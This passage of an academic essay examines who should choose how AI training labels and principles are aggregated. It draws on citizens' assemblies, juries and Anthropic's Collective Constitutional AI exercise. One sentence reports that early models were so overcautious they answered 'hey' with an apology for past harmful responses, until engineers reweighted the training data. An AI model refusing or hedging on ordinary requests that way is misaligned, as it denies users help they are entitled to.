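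Legitimacy doesn't make a norm good, as Bachmann and colleagues concede. They defend democratic control as a precondition for any meaningful control of AI, whether or not the results are good. But the four minimum requirements give little guidance about insults. A majority could decide that a particular slur is harmless without obviously violating any of them, so minorities would need some other protection.

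Kazeev and Phan's criticism also applies to how developers work now. They note that a model "aligned" with people's preferences reflects whichever preferences developers had the budget to sample. If an assembly set a bad rule, people could at least read and challenge it.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Most people have never heard of a soft target, so it would be strange to ask them to vote on one. The usual answer is to divide the choices between the public and experts. Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, argues that citizens should choose society's aims, while the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. These aims are values and the trade-offs between them, including procedural values such as rights. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) quotes him as saying that this puts citizens "in the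 driver's seat".

Part of Christiano's case is that people already rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce, and still get most of what they want. Other people can recognise and use what an expert on tumours knows. Christiano says some people may well be wiser than others about aims too, but that a society with many different values has no uncontroversial way to identify them.

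He also says that citizens may not choose aims that conflict with the values underlying democracy, which he thinks also underlie basic liberal rights. This would rule out, for example, an instruction to ignore everything a certain ethnic group says.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides decisions about AI similarly. Assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and can involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand. Suppose a moderation system starts removing thousands of harmless comments. Engineers should find the fault, but an assembly could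 have decided in advance that they may raise the threshold in the meantime and not take away group B's seats.

Applied to the main choices in an aggregation rule, the division looks something like this:

| Choice | What citizens could decide | What experts would work out |
|---|---|---|
| Jury composition | Which groups are guaranteed seats, and on which topics | How to recruit enough annotators, or predict their ratings well enough, to fill the seats |
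| Minority weighting | How much influence a heavily affected group should have | Which weight gives it that influence, and how many annotators are needed to keep mistakes from deciding cases |
| Hard or soft targets | Whether disagreement should affect what happens to a comment | Which target and training method achieve this |

Jury composition is the choice that most clearly belongs to the public, as long as seats are allocated for fairness. If the seats are meant to bring in knowledge, it makes more sense to ask subject experts who has it.

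Minority weighting belongs with jury composition, since the two can amount to the same rule. But citizens would have to say more than "B should count for more". Christiano requires aims to be definite enough to guide policy, and that instruction is too vague because weights of 2.1 and 5 both satisfy it. The two B's together outvote all eight A's at a weight of 5 but fall well short at 2.1.

The choice between hard and soft targets seems to be a means to an end, and it often changes a model's confidence more than its decisions. An assembly that wants fairer decisions would do better to say what it wants, such as human review of every comment that people disagree about, and leave the choice of target to engineers.

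According to Christiano, citizens need to choose society's aims and also have reasonable confidence that society is pursuing them. That confidence requires knowledge, which is unevenly spread. A developer using an aggregation rule could publish how many decisions group B's guaranteed seats changed in the past year. Most people would learn more from this than from a technical description of the model, though someone independent would have to check the number.

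### Value judgements inside technical work

The division works only if experts can choose the means without also choosing some of the aims. Many philosophers of science doubt that they can, because of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. As Richard Rudner argued in 1953, evidence is almost never complete, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies this argument to models that sort cases into two categories, such as patients with and without a disease.

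A decision threshold shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that a scan shows a tumour, *M* the harm from missing one and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Staying silent causes an expected harm of *pM*, and raising the alarm causes (1 − *p*)*F*. It is therefore better to raise the alarm when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a scan should be 0.1. If wrongly blocking a comment is four times as bad as letting an abusive one through, the threshold for blocking should be 0.8. An engineer who sets it at 0.8 has accepted that four-to-one ratio, perhaps without thinking about it.

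In this case the aims and the means come apart quite easily. Citizens could discuss how the two mistakes compare, and an engineer could turn their answer into a number, provided that the model's scores really are probabilities. (Perspective's weren't.)

Other value judgements are harder to separate from technical choices. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that people who look for values only in the data and the final decisions overlook the design choices in between. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments of this sort are hasty, because designers also have good reasons that concern only learning from evidence. But he agrees that acting on those reasons inevitably involves other kinds of value judgement.

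Cleaning the data is an ordinary example. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) observes that data quality can conflict with representativeness, and that choosing between them is a choice of values. A developer might drop every annotator with an unusual pattern of answers, and the project plan would probably list this as quality control. The labels will be more consistent, but the developer may lose most of group B.

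Training a chatbot's reward model involves a less obvious choice. Suppose ten annotators compare three answers to a political question. One answer takes the side that six of them support, one sets out both sides fairly, and one declines to discuss the subject. The six rank the partisan answer first, the balanced answer second, and the refusal last. The other four rank the balanced answer first, the refusal second, and the partisan answer last.

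Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the standard training method ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Of the ten annotators, four prefer the balanced answer to the partisan one and all ten prefer it to the refusal, so it wins 14 of 20 comparisons and scores 0.7. The partisan answer wins six of ten comparisons against each alternative and scores 0.6, so the reward model would favour the balanced answer.

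Many developers, however, first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This produces a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The partisan answer wins both of its contests by six to four, so it now comes first, although nobody's political views have changed. The developer may have seen the majority vote as a way to remove noise, but using it is clearly a decision about political neutrality.

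Neither rule is obviously right. Borda tends to select answers that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards blandness, while Copeland can select an answer that a large minority detests. Citizens could have a useful opinion about which rule to use, but only if someone tells them there is a choice.

Expert advice also involves inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss better policies, while the opposite error may lead governments to waste money and harm the people they meant to help. An expert who tells an assembly that the choice between hard and soft targets makes no practical difference takes a similar risk. The evidence supports that claim for some tasks, but the expert still has to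 judge whether it is strong enough for the assembly to drop the subject.

Bachmann and colleagues worry that developers with this kind of authority can easily disregard public opinion altogether by citing the need for a model's architecture and training settings to suit the task and be technically feasible. They don't make this point about labels, but a company could easily say that its software can't handle soft targets. Bachmann and colleagues also want a democratic decision on how much each group's preferences count, so that technical arguments can't override what the public says.

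They don't want citizens to choose optimisation algorithms. For architectures, they suggest that experts could identify the options powerful enough for the task and people's preferences could decide among them. They also suggest using those preferences only to rule out options that people find unacceptable. Either approach would work for aggregation rules. A developer who wanted to exclude a rule would then have to name the requirement it fails, and an outside expert could check that claim. That seems a better safeguard than writing a permanent list of which questions are technical and which are political, since even data cleaning can be both.

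It would still leave experts to describe the options. Ivanković argues against Christiano that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so whoever frames a choice can influence the values people express. Aggregation rules are unusually sensitive to wording. For the comment with ten annotators, an organiser could ask an assembly to give group B "half the seats" or to give each B annotator "four votes". Both give the same result, but the second sounds much less fair.

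## Whether the public can understand the choices

Someone who likes a rule when it is called "half the seats" but dislikes it when it is called "four votes" has reacted to the name without understanding the rule. Understanding a rule can mean knowing how it works well enough to apply it to a set of labels by hand. It can also mean being able to predict what the rule does to cases, such as whether a particular comment stays up, or seeing who gains and who loses from it.

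A person can have one kind of understanding without the others. Many people know that a progressive income tax falls more heavily on the rich but couldn't work out anyone's bill. A payroll clerk who works out bills all day may not know which groups pay most of the tax.

### What a decision-maker needs to know

Anyone who chooses an aggregation rule for other people needs above all to know who gains and loses from it, because the case for public control rests on the fact that the rule determines whose judgement prevails. They also need to foresee, at least roughly, how much the rule will change the outcomes of cases. If a group wants more comments removed, a rule that removes ten more a year favours that group, and so does one that removes ten thousand more, but a sensible person might support only the milder rule.

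Knowing how the rule works matters least. If citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means, the experts do the arithmetic anyway. But some knowledge of it protects people against bad advice. For example, giving B annotators half the seats and giving each of them a weight of four produce the same result when there are two B annotators, but different results when there is only one. Someone who had seen only the first case wouldn't expect the difference. A public body needs at least a few people, whether members or independent advisers, who can check the arithmetic.

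The three main choices in an aggregation rule differ in how hard they are to understand. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Choice | How it works | What it does to cases | Who gains and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury composition | Easy to picture, but the picture is partly wrong | Hard without software | Easy between groups, hard within them |
| Minority weighting | Easy | Hard | Fairly easy |
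| Soft targets | Hard | Hard without knowing the threshold | Very hard |

Most people know roughly what a jury is, which helps them understand jury learning but can also mislead them. Unlike courtroom jurors, the predicted jurors in jury learning never hear evidence or argue with one another. An assembly member who hears "six seats for women" could easily imagine six women discussing the decision. The seats make it clear which groups have influence, but not which people within each group the system will draw.

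Minority weighting takes one line of arithmetic to explain, but most people would expect a big increase in weight to do more than a small one, and that isn't always true. If two of eight annotators in group A and both annotators in group B call a comment toxic, and each A label counts as 1, raising the weight of each B label from 1.9 to 2.1 reverses the decision, while raising it further to 10 changes nothing.

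Soft targets are the hardest to judge. Understanding them requires some idea of how a model learns from probabilities, and it isn't obvious who benefits from them. Even someone who understands them can't tell what will happen to a comment without knowing the threshold.

### How 160 residents learned about voting systems

The closest precedent for this kind of public decision is the choice of a voting system. A voting system is much like a label aggregation rule, since both combine many people's conflicting choices into one result. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia asked residents chosen by lot to recommend a voting system.

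British Columbia used first past the post, in which each district elects the candidate with the most votes. In 1996 the party with the most votes across the province lost the election. In 2001 the Liberals won 58% of the vote and 77 of the 79 seats. The Liberal government then set up the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, which described its work in its final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004).

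The province's election office drew names at random from the voters' list in each district, balanced by age and sex. The Assembly's staff sent out 23,034 letters, and 1,715 people replied to say they were interested. Of these, 964 came to a selection meeting to learn what the work involved, and those who were still willing put their names in a hat. One man and one woman were drawn from each district, for a total of 158 members. None of them was Indigenous, so staff drew two more members from the Indigenous people who had attended the meetings.

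Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, followed the Assembly for eighteen months and interviewed about a third of its members. Their schooling ranged from six years to an Oxford doctorate, and the average was somewhat above the province's. Visible minorities held 11% of the seats but made up 22% of the population. A similar shortfall in an assembly on abusive comments would leave out many of the people with the most at stake. Members had also volunteered, and many told Lang they joined to learn something new. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about how people who would have ignored the invitation would do.

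The teaching took six weekends between January and March 2004. Two political scientists from the University of British Columbia, Kenneth Carty and Campbell Sharman, designed the course and taught most of it, and visiting experts from New Zealand and Britain taught one weekend. A typical weekend had three lectures. After each one, members split into twelve discussion groups led by graduate students.

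In May and June, members held 50 public hearings, which about 3,000 people attended. The Assembly also received 1,603 written submissions. When members met again in the autumn, they first settled on three values they wanted in a voting system: a fair match between votes and seats, effective local representation, and more choice for voters. Then they worked out two systems in detail.

Members compared what two voting systems would do to parties, the legislature and the government. Under the single transferable vote, or STV, voters rank the candidates in a district that elects several people. If a voter's favourite has no chance, or has more votes than needed to win, the vote moves to the next name on the list. The other, a mixed system, keeps single-member districts and adds seats from party lists to correct the overall result. Members chose STV by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted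 142 to 11 against keeping first past the post and 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the province.

All of this cost 5.5 million Canadian dollars, according to Lang, including 150 dollars to each member for every day of meetings.

### What the members learned, and from whom

*When Citizens Decide*, by Patrick Fournier and colleagues, says that assembly members "initially knew basically nothing about electoral systems" (quoted in French's 2012 review, *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*). *Do citizens' assemblies make reasoned choices?* (Blais, Carty and Fournier 2009) points out that within a year members had designed a workable version of STV, which few of them had heard of before they started. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a summary of nearly 70 studies, reports that assemblies reliably increase their members' knowledge.

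French is sceptical of many claims made for assemblies but doesn't dispute that members learned. French isn't surprised that people can pass their professors' tests after so much effort and expense, and is more worried about the professors. In his first lecture, Carty told members that first past the post forces choices into a simplistic for-or-against framework, while "consensual" systems let more opinions into the legislature. An observer in one of that day's discussion groups found members already sympathetic to a less adversarial politics.

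Fournier and colleagues found no bias in how staff presented the options, and members didn't feel that staff had led them in any direction. But they also wrote that it is hard to believe the experts had no influence at all. Carty, who co-wrote both that book and the chapter with Blais, had taught the members he was assessing.

The members' choice of STV is also some evidence of independence, because several expert panels in Canada and most members of the public who spoke at the hearings had favoured the mixed system. Lang reports that the choice was an unpleasant surprise to many politicians, who saw STV as a way to weaken parties. The members had clearly not just adopted the standard expert opinion, although their own teachers may still have influenced them.

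The Netherlands launched a similar assembly in early 2006, and Ontario's, with 104 members, began work that autumn. *How are citizen assemblies perceived and received?*, a conference poster, notes that all three ran for almost a year, during which participants learned about electoral systems, consulted the public and deliberated. Ontario's members recommended the mixed system that British Columbia's had rejected. Fournier and colleagues think the two groups chose differently because they valued different objectives. French sees this as a problem because an assembly is meant to reach the conclusion that any other representative group would have reached with the same training.

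If aggregation rules are partly about values, two well-taught assemblies could easily disagree about them too. Provinces can have different voting systems, but a company with one moderation model for the whole world would have to decide which assembly to follow.

### The voters who had not taken the course

British Columbia put the recommendation to a referendum on May 17, 2005. According to the Canadian Parliamentary Review, the proposal needed 60% of the vote overall and a majority in 60% of the constituencies. It got 57.3% of the vote and failed.

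That result is remarkable because polls before the vote found that only a third of the population had heard of the Assembly or the referendum. French describes a study by Fred Cutler and colleagues that divides the supporters into two groups. The larger group needed to know that the Assembly's members were ordinary people who had deliberated fairly and more or less agreed, while the smaller one needed reassurance that the members knew what they were doing. On this account, many voters didn't have to understand STV, because they could rely on people like themselves who did.

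Later votes make this explanation look optimistic. Only 37% of Ontario's voters supported their assembly's proposal in 2007, and when British Columbia voted on STV again in 2009, support fell to 39%. Fournier and colleagues blame a lack of information. They found that the few voters who knew about the assemblies and the reforms were more favourable, and their simulation suggested that the proposals would have done much better if everyone had known as much. French replies that these voters may have followed the issue because they already disliked the old system, in which case informing everyone else might not have changed many votes.

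The newest case is in Yukon, a territory in northern Canada. A 38-member citizens' assembly recommended a ranked ballot in 2024, according to Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite*, and the government put the idea to voters at the next election, in November 2025. Just over 56% of voters (10,186 of 18,130) supported it, as The Canadian Press reported in *Electoral reform not priority, despite vote* (2025), but the vote wasn't binding. The incoming premier, Currie Dixon, called the exercise a waste of money, according to *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025).

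An assembly's recommendation on jury seats would go to people who had not taken the assembly's course, such as a company's executives, its users, or a regulator's board, even though a referendum is unlikely. In British Columbia, assembly members came to feel a gulf between themselves and everyone else. Fewer than a third found the public hearings "very informative", and some complained that speakers couldn't explain the systems they were promoting. Fournier and colleagues conclude that an assembly is a last resort, to be used when people broadly agree that there is a problem and that ordinary politics has failed to solve it. British Columbia had two lopsided elections as evidence of a problem, whereas label aggregation has had no comparable scandal and most people don't know it exists.

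### What carries over to labels

The assemblies are good evidence that ordinary people can learn an obscure technical subject well enough to choose between rules. STV is harder to explain than jury composition or minority weighting, and probably at least as hard as soft targets. But members had several kinds of help that an assembly on labels would lack.

One difference is that every member had lived under first past the post, and most had probably voted under it, while very few people have ever labelled data for an AI system. This inexperience is easy to fix. Members of a group setting aggregation rules could spend their first morning labelling fifty comments and then compare answers, which would teach them more about disagreement between annotators than a lecture would.

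The lack of a public record is a bigger problem. Members could ask what had happened in Ireland, Australia and Britain, which have used systems like STV, in some cases for decades. Irish governments have twice tried to abolish STV by referendum and lost. Label aggregation rules have almost no such record. Companies seldom say which rules they use, and the best evidence on jury seats comes from a study with sixteen moderators and a fictional platform.

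There are also few people who can teach the subject. Even assemblies on electoral systems have relied on some of the same experts. Jonathan Rose, a political scientist who helped lead the teaching at Ontario's assembly, was academic director of Yukon's, according to Queen's University's *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote* (2025). Probably even fewer people could teach a course on label aggregation, and some of them work for companies with an interest in the outcome.

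Labels are easier to study than votes in one respect, because annotators' labels don't depend on what a developer later does with them. The British Columbia report charts how the 2001 election might have come out under STV. This must have taken some guesswork, because voters had marked one name and nobody knew their second choices. Parties would also have campaigned differently under another system. With labels, a developer can apply ten different rules to the same set and see exactly which training targets change. Models trained on those targets would still make their own mistakes, but an assembly could see those too.

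### What people understand from a short explanation

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann et al., 2020) tested what people understand about fairness metrics from a written explanation alone. These metrics are mathematical tests of whether a system treats groups equally. Like aggregation rules, they are simple to write down but hard to think through.

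In the first survey, 147 Americans read about a rule called demographic parity. The hiring version requires that if 40% of applicants are women, 40% of the people who get job offers are women too. Participants answered nine questions about what the rule required and allowed, such as whether it always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The average score was 6.2 out of 9.

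For the second survey, Saha and colleagues randomly gave 349 people one of four rules, this time with pictures as well. The hardest rule required that qualified men and qualified women be denied offers at the same rate. Several participants objected that they couldn't see why a company would turn down qualified people at all. After the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit well with the rest of the test, the average score across all four rules was 53%. That is poor, because guessing would earn over 40% on the original nine questions, seven of which had only two possible answers.

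People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Graduates made up 43% of the sample but only 29% of the country, so the general public might score a little lower.

People were bad at judging their own understanding. In the second survey, their confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores, though the first survey had found a moderate link. An organiser therefore learns very little by asking an assembly whether everyone follows. Many participants also replaced the rule with their own idea of fairness. In the first survey, 57 people said they did this at least partly, and they averaged under 5 points, compared with about 7 for those who used only the rule they had been given.

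The most troubling finding for public consultation is that people who understood the rule better tended to agree with it less. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed. The second survey found a much weaker link in the same direction. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may also see its trade-offs. If so, wide support for "equal seats for every group" in a poll may partly reflect how few respondents have thought about those trade-offs.

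These results come from surveys that took about 15 minutes, with no one to teach people or answer their questions. They show that a page of text is not enough, but they don't show whether more time would help. The test also mixed questions about how a rule works with questions about what it allows, so it can't show which kind people found harder. An assembly could use the method to test members on both before they vote, as long as the purpose was to find what needs explaining again and not to exclude anyone.

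### Citizens' juries on AI

People do better when they have several days and a more familiar question. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that makes it less accurate (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). A citizens' jury is a smaller, shorter version of a citizens' assembly. Each jury had 18 members, who broadly matched England's population, met for five days and received £500 each.

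The jurors compared three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, one was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. They voted on which to use in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and predicting whether someone will reoffend in a criminal justice case.

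| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit the situations. In the kidney case, one juror compared a patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up. An unsuccessful job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time. To reach these conclusions, the jurors needed to understand what each system would do and whom it would help or harm, but not how deep learning works. Their comments suggest that they understood these effects, though nobody seems to have tested them on it.

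The choice of witnesses may explain some of the contrast. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from job applicants or people accused of crimes. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this. They also chose accuracy figures that made the trade-off clear instead of using figures from real systems. Label aggregation seldom offers such a clear trade-off, because a rule that protects one group better may also make more mistakes about that group.

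The two juries agreed on most questions but not on recruitment. Fourteen of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the partial explanation, while Manchester's split evenly between the three systems, even though both juries saw the same materials and heard the same presentations. Small groups can differ by chance or because of how a discussion goes, so running more than one jury is worthwhile.

Studying the same trade-off with a survey costs much less. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* gave participants short definitions of "accurate" and "explainable", checked that they had understood them, and had them set a slider between the two for several uses of AI. This works for two ideas that can each be defined in a sentence. It would probably work for jury seats, but soft targets would need a longer introduction.

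### A jury without a system to judge

A more recent jury in Brussels, which considered an AI system for sharing out electricity during shortages, had a harder time. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped organise the jury, openly describe what went wrong.

The organisers selected 20 residents from about 100 volunteers. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the third, although participants were paid and the sessions were at weekends. The organisers invited a computer scientist and a legal scholar as experts. They could have invited people from local energy-sharing groups but didn't, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert.

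The organisers also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that the process was biased, mainly because there was no debate about whether AI was necessary or desirable. The organisers of an assembly on aggregation rules could easily make the same mistake. To avoid it, they would have to let members conclude that no rule for combining labels is good enough for some comments and that a person should read them.

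Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, but nobody could tell them because the system didn't exist. They wrote stories about the future and debated which of two imaginary households should get power first. They produced seven principles, including that the system must guarantee everyone's primary needs and redistribute in favour of the disadvantaged. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list looks much like the abstract principles experts write without consulting anybody.

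The jurors had asked the right questions, but those questions had no answers, so better teaching wouldn't have helped. It would be just as hard to say anything definite about minority weighting in general. Members need to see real comments and labels, and the results of each rule, before they can give instructions an engineer could follow.

### Showing the comments instead of the formula

A briefing could focus on comments that the rules would treat differently. Engineers would train one model for each proposed rule and run all the models on the same new comments. For each comment on which the models disagree, members would see the comment, who objected to it, and what happens to it under each rule. For the rest, members need only the number of comments and a few examples.

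We can compare majority vote with a jury that gives B half the seats, again using eight A annotators and two B annotators. In the simplest case, the site removes anything labeled toxic under the rule.

| Who calls the comment toxic | Majority vote | Half the seats for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 A's and both B's | Stays up | Removed |
| 5 A's and one B | Removed | Removed |
| 6 A's and neither B | Removed | Stays up |

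An assembly might give B half the seats to protect B from abuse, without realising that this also leaves up comments that three quarters of the A's find toxic, as the bottom row shows. Few people would notice this from the formula. Members who saw the comments themselves might ask for a different rule, such as removing anything that either the majority or the half-and-half jury calls toxic.

The two rules always agree when one B objects and the other doesn't, as in one of the table's cases. If *a* is the number of A's who object, the toxic share is *a*/16 + 1/4 under the half-and-half jury and (*a* + 1)/10 under majority vote, and both exceed one half exactly when *a* is more than 4. With this group of annotators, the assembly's choice therefore matters only for comments on which the two B's agree with each other, and that is much easier to discuss than a weight of four.

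Example cases would also help members understand the choice between soft targets and majority labels. If models trained on each remove nearly the same comments, members will see few differences and can spend their time on something else. If the site sends uncertain comments to human moderators, the briefing should show which comments each model would send.

Members could then predict how each rule will label a new comment before the organisers show them the result. This would reveal gaps in understanding that a show of hands would miss, and it would be more interesting than a quiz on the formula.

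### Who picks the comments

Whoever picks the examples can influence the vote. An organiser who wanted more seats for B could show members twenty vicious attacks on B that majority vote leaves up, while an opponent could show them twenty harmless jokes that the half-and-half jury removes. This worry is realistic because most of the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' survey favoured the groups that their sample comments attacked.

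Even without the examples, the briefing's wording would steer people. A slanted selection of comments is also easier to challenge than a slanted description, because anyone with the full list can check what the organisers left out.

The simplest protection is to draw the comments at random from all those the rules disagree on. If the rules disagreed as often as the moderators' juries and the standard classifier did, they would disagree on 136 of every thousand comments, and members could read only a fraction of those. But if one kind of comment makes up 5% of a large collection of disagreements, a random draw of 30 has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of missing it entirely. It would be safer to group the disagreements by who objected, draw some from each group, and tell members how big each group is, because a rare but shocking kind of comment could otherwise look typical.

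Advocates for each side could also add a few comments, as long as members know who chose them. In England, an independent panel of three people checked all the juries' materials for bias towards accuracy or explainability, and a similar panel could check the comments.

Organisers can measure how much the choice of examples affects the vote. They could split an assembly of 160 at random, give each half a different random set of comments, and take a first vote before the halves meet. With 80 people in each half, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points between their votes could easily be chance. A much larger gap would mean that the vote depended on which comments members read, or on how the discussion went in each half, and that members needed to see more comments before deciding.

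None of these precautions helps with comments that are missing from the collection. For example, if the developer gathered few comments about disabled people, no sampling method will show members how the rules affect that group. Members should therefore be able to ask for comments on subjects they choose, and the developer should have to collect and label them. French reports that Lang, after watching the British Columbia assembly, wanted members of such bodies to have more freedom and training to take the lead in this way, because even balanced information at the start neglects some relevant issues.

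## What collective constitution exercises ask people and what they leave to staff

AI developers have asked large groups of people how their chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project let about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a study of similar size across 19 countries in 2025, and in January 2026 it published a way to score chatbot answers using the data.

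Participants disagreed, and in each exercise staff chose how to combine their answers. This is the same kind of decision as choosing a label aggregation rule. The organisers have published enough detail to show who made which choices.

### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

Anthropic trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Those choices serve as training data in place of human labels. Anthropic's staff had written the list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which members of the public supplied the list.

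A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools didn't track. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275. Some of these decisions were debatable, such as rejecting a statement that AI should be kept from people with criminal records.

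The organisers also wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference, since participants had 275 statements to vote on by the end. But at least nine of the 21 appear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution and the company's overlapped by about half. Although participants voted for the statements they shared, some of that overlap was there because staff had included the company's principles in the vote.

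### Multiplying agreement across groups

The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Staff scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by that of the other. If 90% of each group agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

This can give a different result from counting everyone together. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300:

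| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 98% | 65% | 88% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 97% | 82% | 0.73 |

The second statement is the most popular overall but has the lowest score. Group sizes don't enter the calculation, so 300 people have as much influence as 700. A jury can have a similar effect if group B gets half the seats, however few members it has. Multiplication is harsher than an evenly split jury because a statement that nobody in one group supports scores zero, even if everyone in the other group supports it. Huang and colleagues chose this score partly to protect against the tyranny of the majority.

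The protection depends on how the software draws the groups. A statement with 86% support in every group scores 0.74 with two groups but 0.64 with three, so it could fail only because the software found a third group. The software also groups people who vote alike, so disabled participants, for instance, would have had their own score only if they had voted differently enough from everyone else to form a group.

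To set a cut-off, staff counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below it. The team matched the lengths because they worried that training might fail on a list much longer or shorter than one that had already worked. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it is unrelated to how much agreement a principle should need.

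Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same experiment, describes how staff merged similar statements, partly so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it separately. Ten statements about objectivity and bias became four, for example. Keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and Anthropic says it isn't sure it made the right trade-off. The resulting 75 principles all had equal weight, so "Choose the response that is least scary" counted as much as the principle against harming people.

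Staff also reworded every statement to fit the training method. One starting statement was that the AI should never give information unless it is very confident the information is valid. Staff turned this into an instruction to choose the response *least likely* to give information without that confidence. The original prohibits such answers, but a dubious answer can satisfy the new version if the alternative is more dubious.

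### What the votes left undecided

Two of the statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups were direct opposites, both written by staff. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore has no principle on the subject, but users will still ask the model questions on which individual liberty and the common good conflict.

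Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to find out how much a constitution leaves open. Researchers apply the same principles in several ways, such as giving the whole list to an AI judge, counting each principle as one vote, or following the most accurate principle that applies. If these methods pick different responses, the method of applying the list has settled a choice that the list itself left open.

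Engineers also decided during training how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Early versions of the models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, so the team gave the harmlessness data less weight until human evaluators found the balance better. Participants never saw this question, although citizens could have had useful opinions on it.

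The final comparison used two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the company's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes, including disability and religion, although Anthropic calls the difference small.

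Human raters also compared the models in conversation. They rated the company's model 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, and in their abstract they describe the models as equivalent.

The public model's answers to opinion surveys were less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which wouldn't answer surveys the way they would. A developer who judged public control by how closely a model's opinions match the public's would have counted this as a failure.

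None of these tests measured how well the model followed its constitution. The team found some responses consistent with it, such as the public's model refusing to tell a scary story, but a few examples can't show that participants generally got what they voted for.

### What happened to the method

Anthropic took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. It doesn't seem to have used the method for the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the new constitution's 79 pages never refer to the experiment. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but doesn't mention a public vote.

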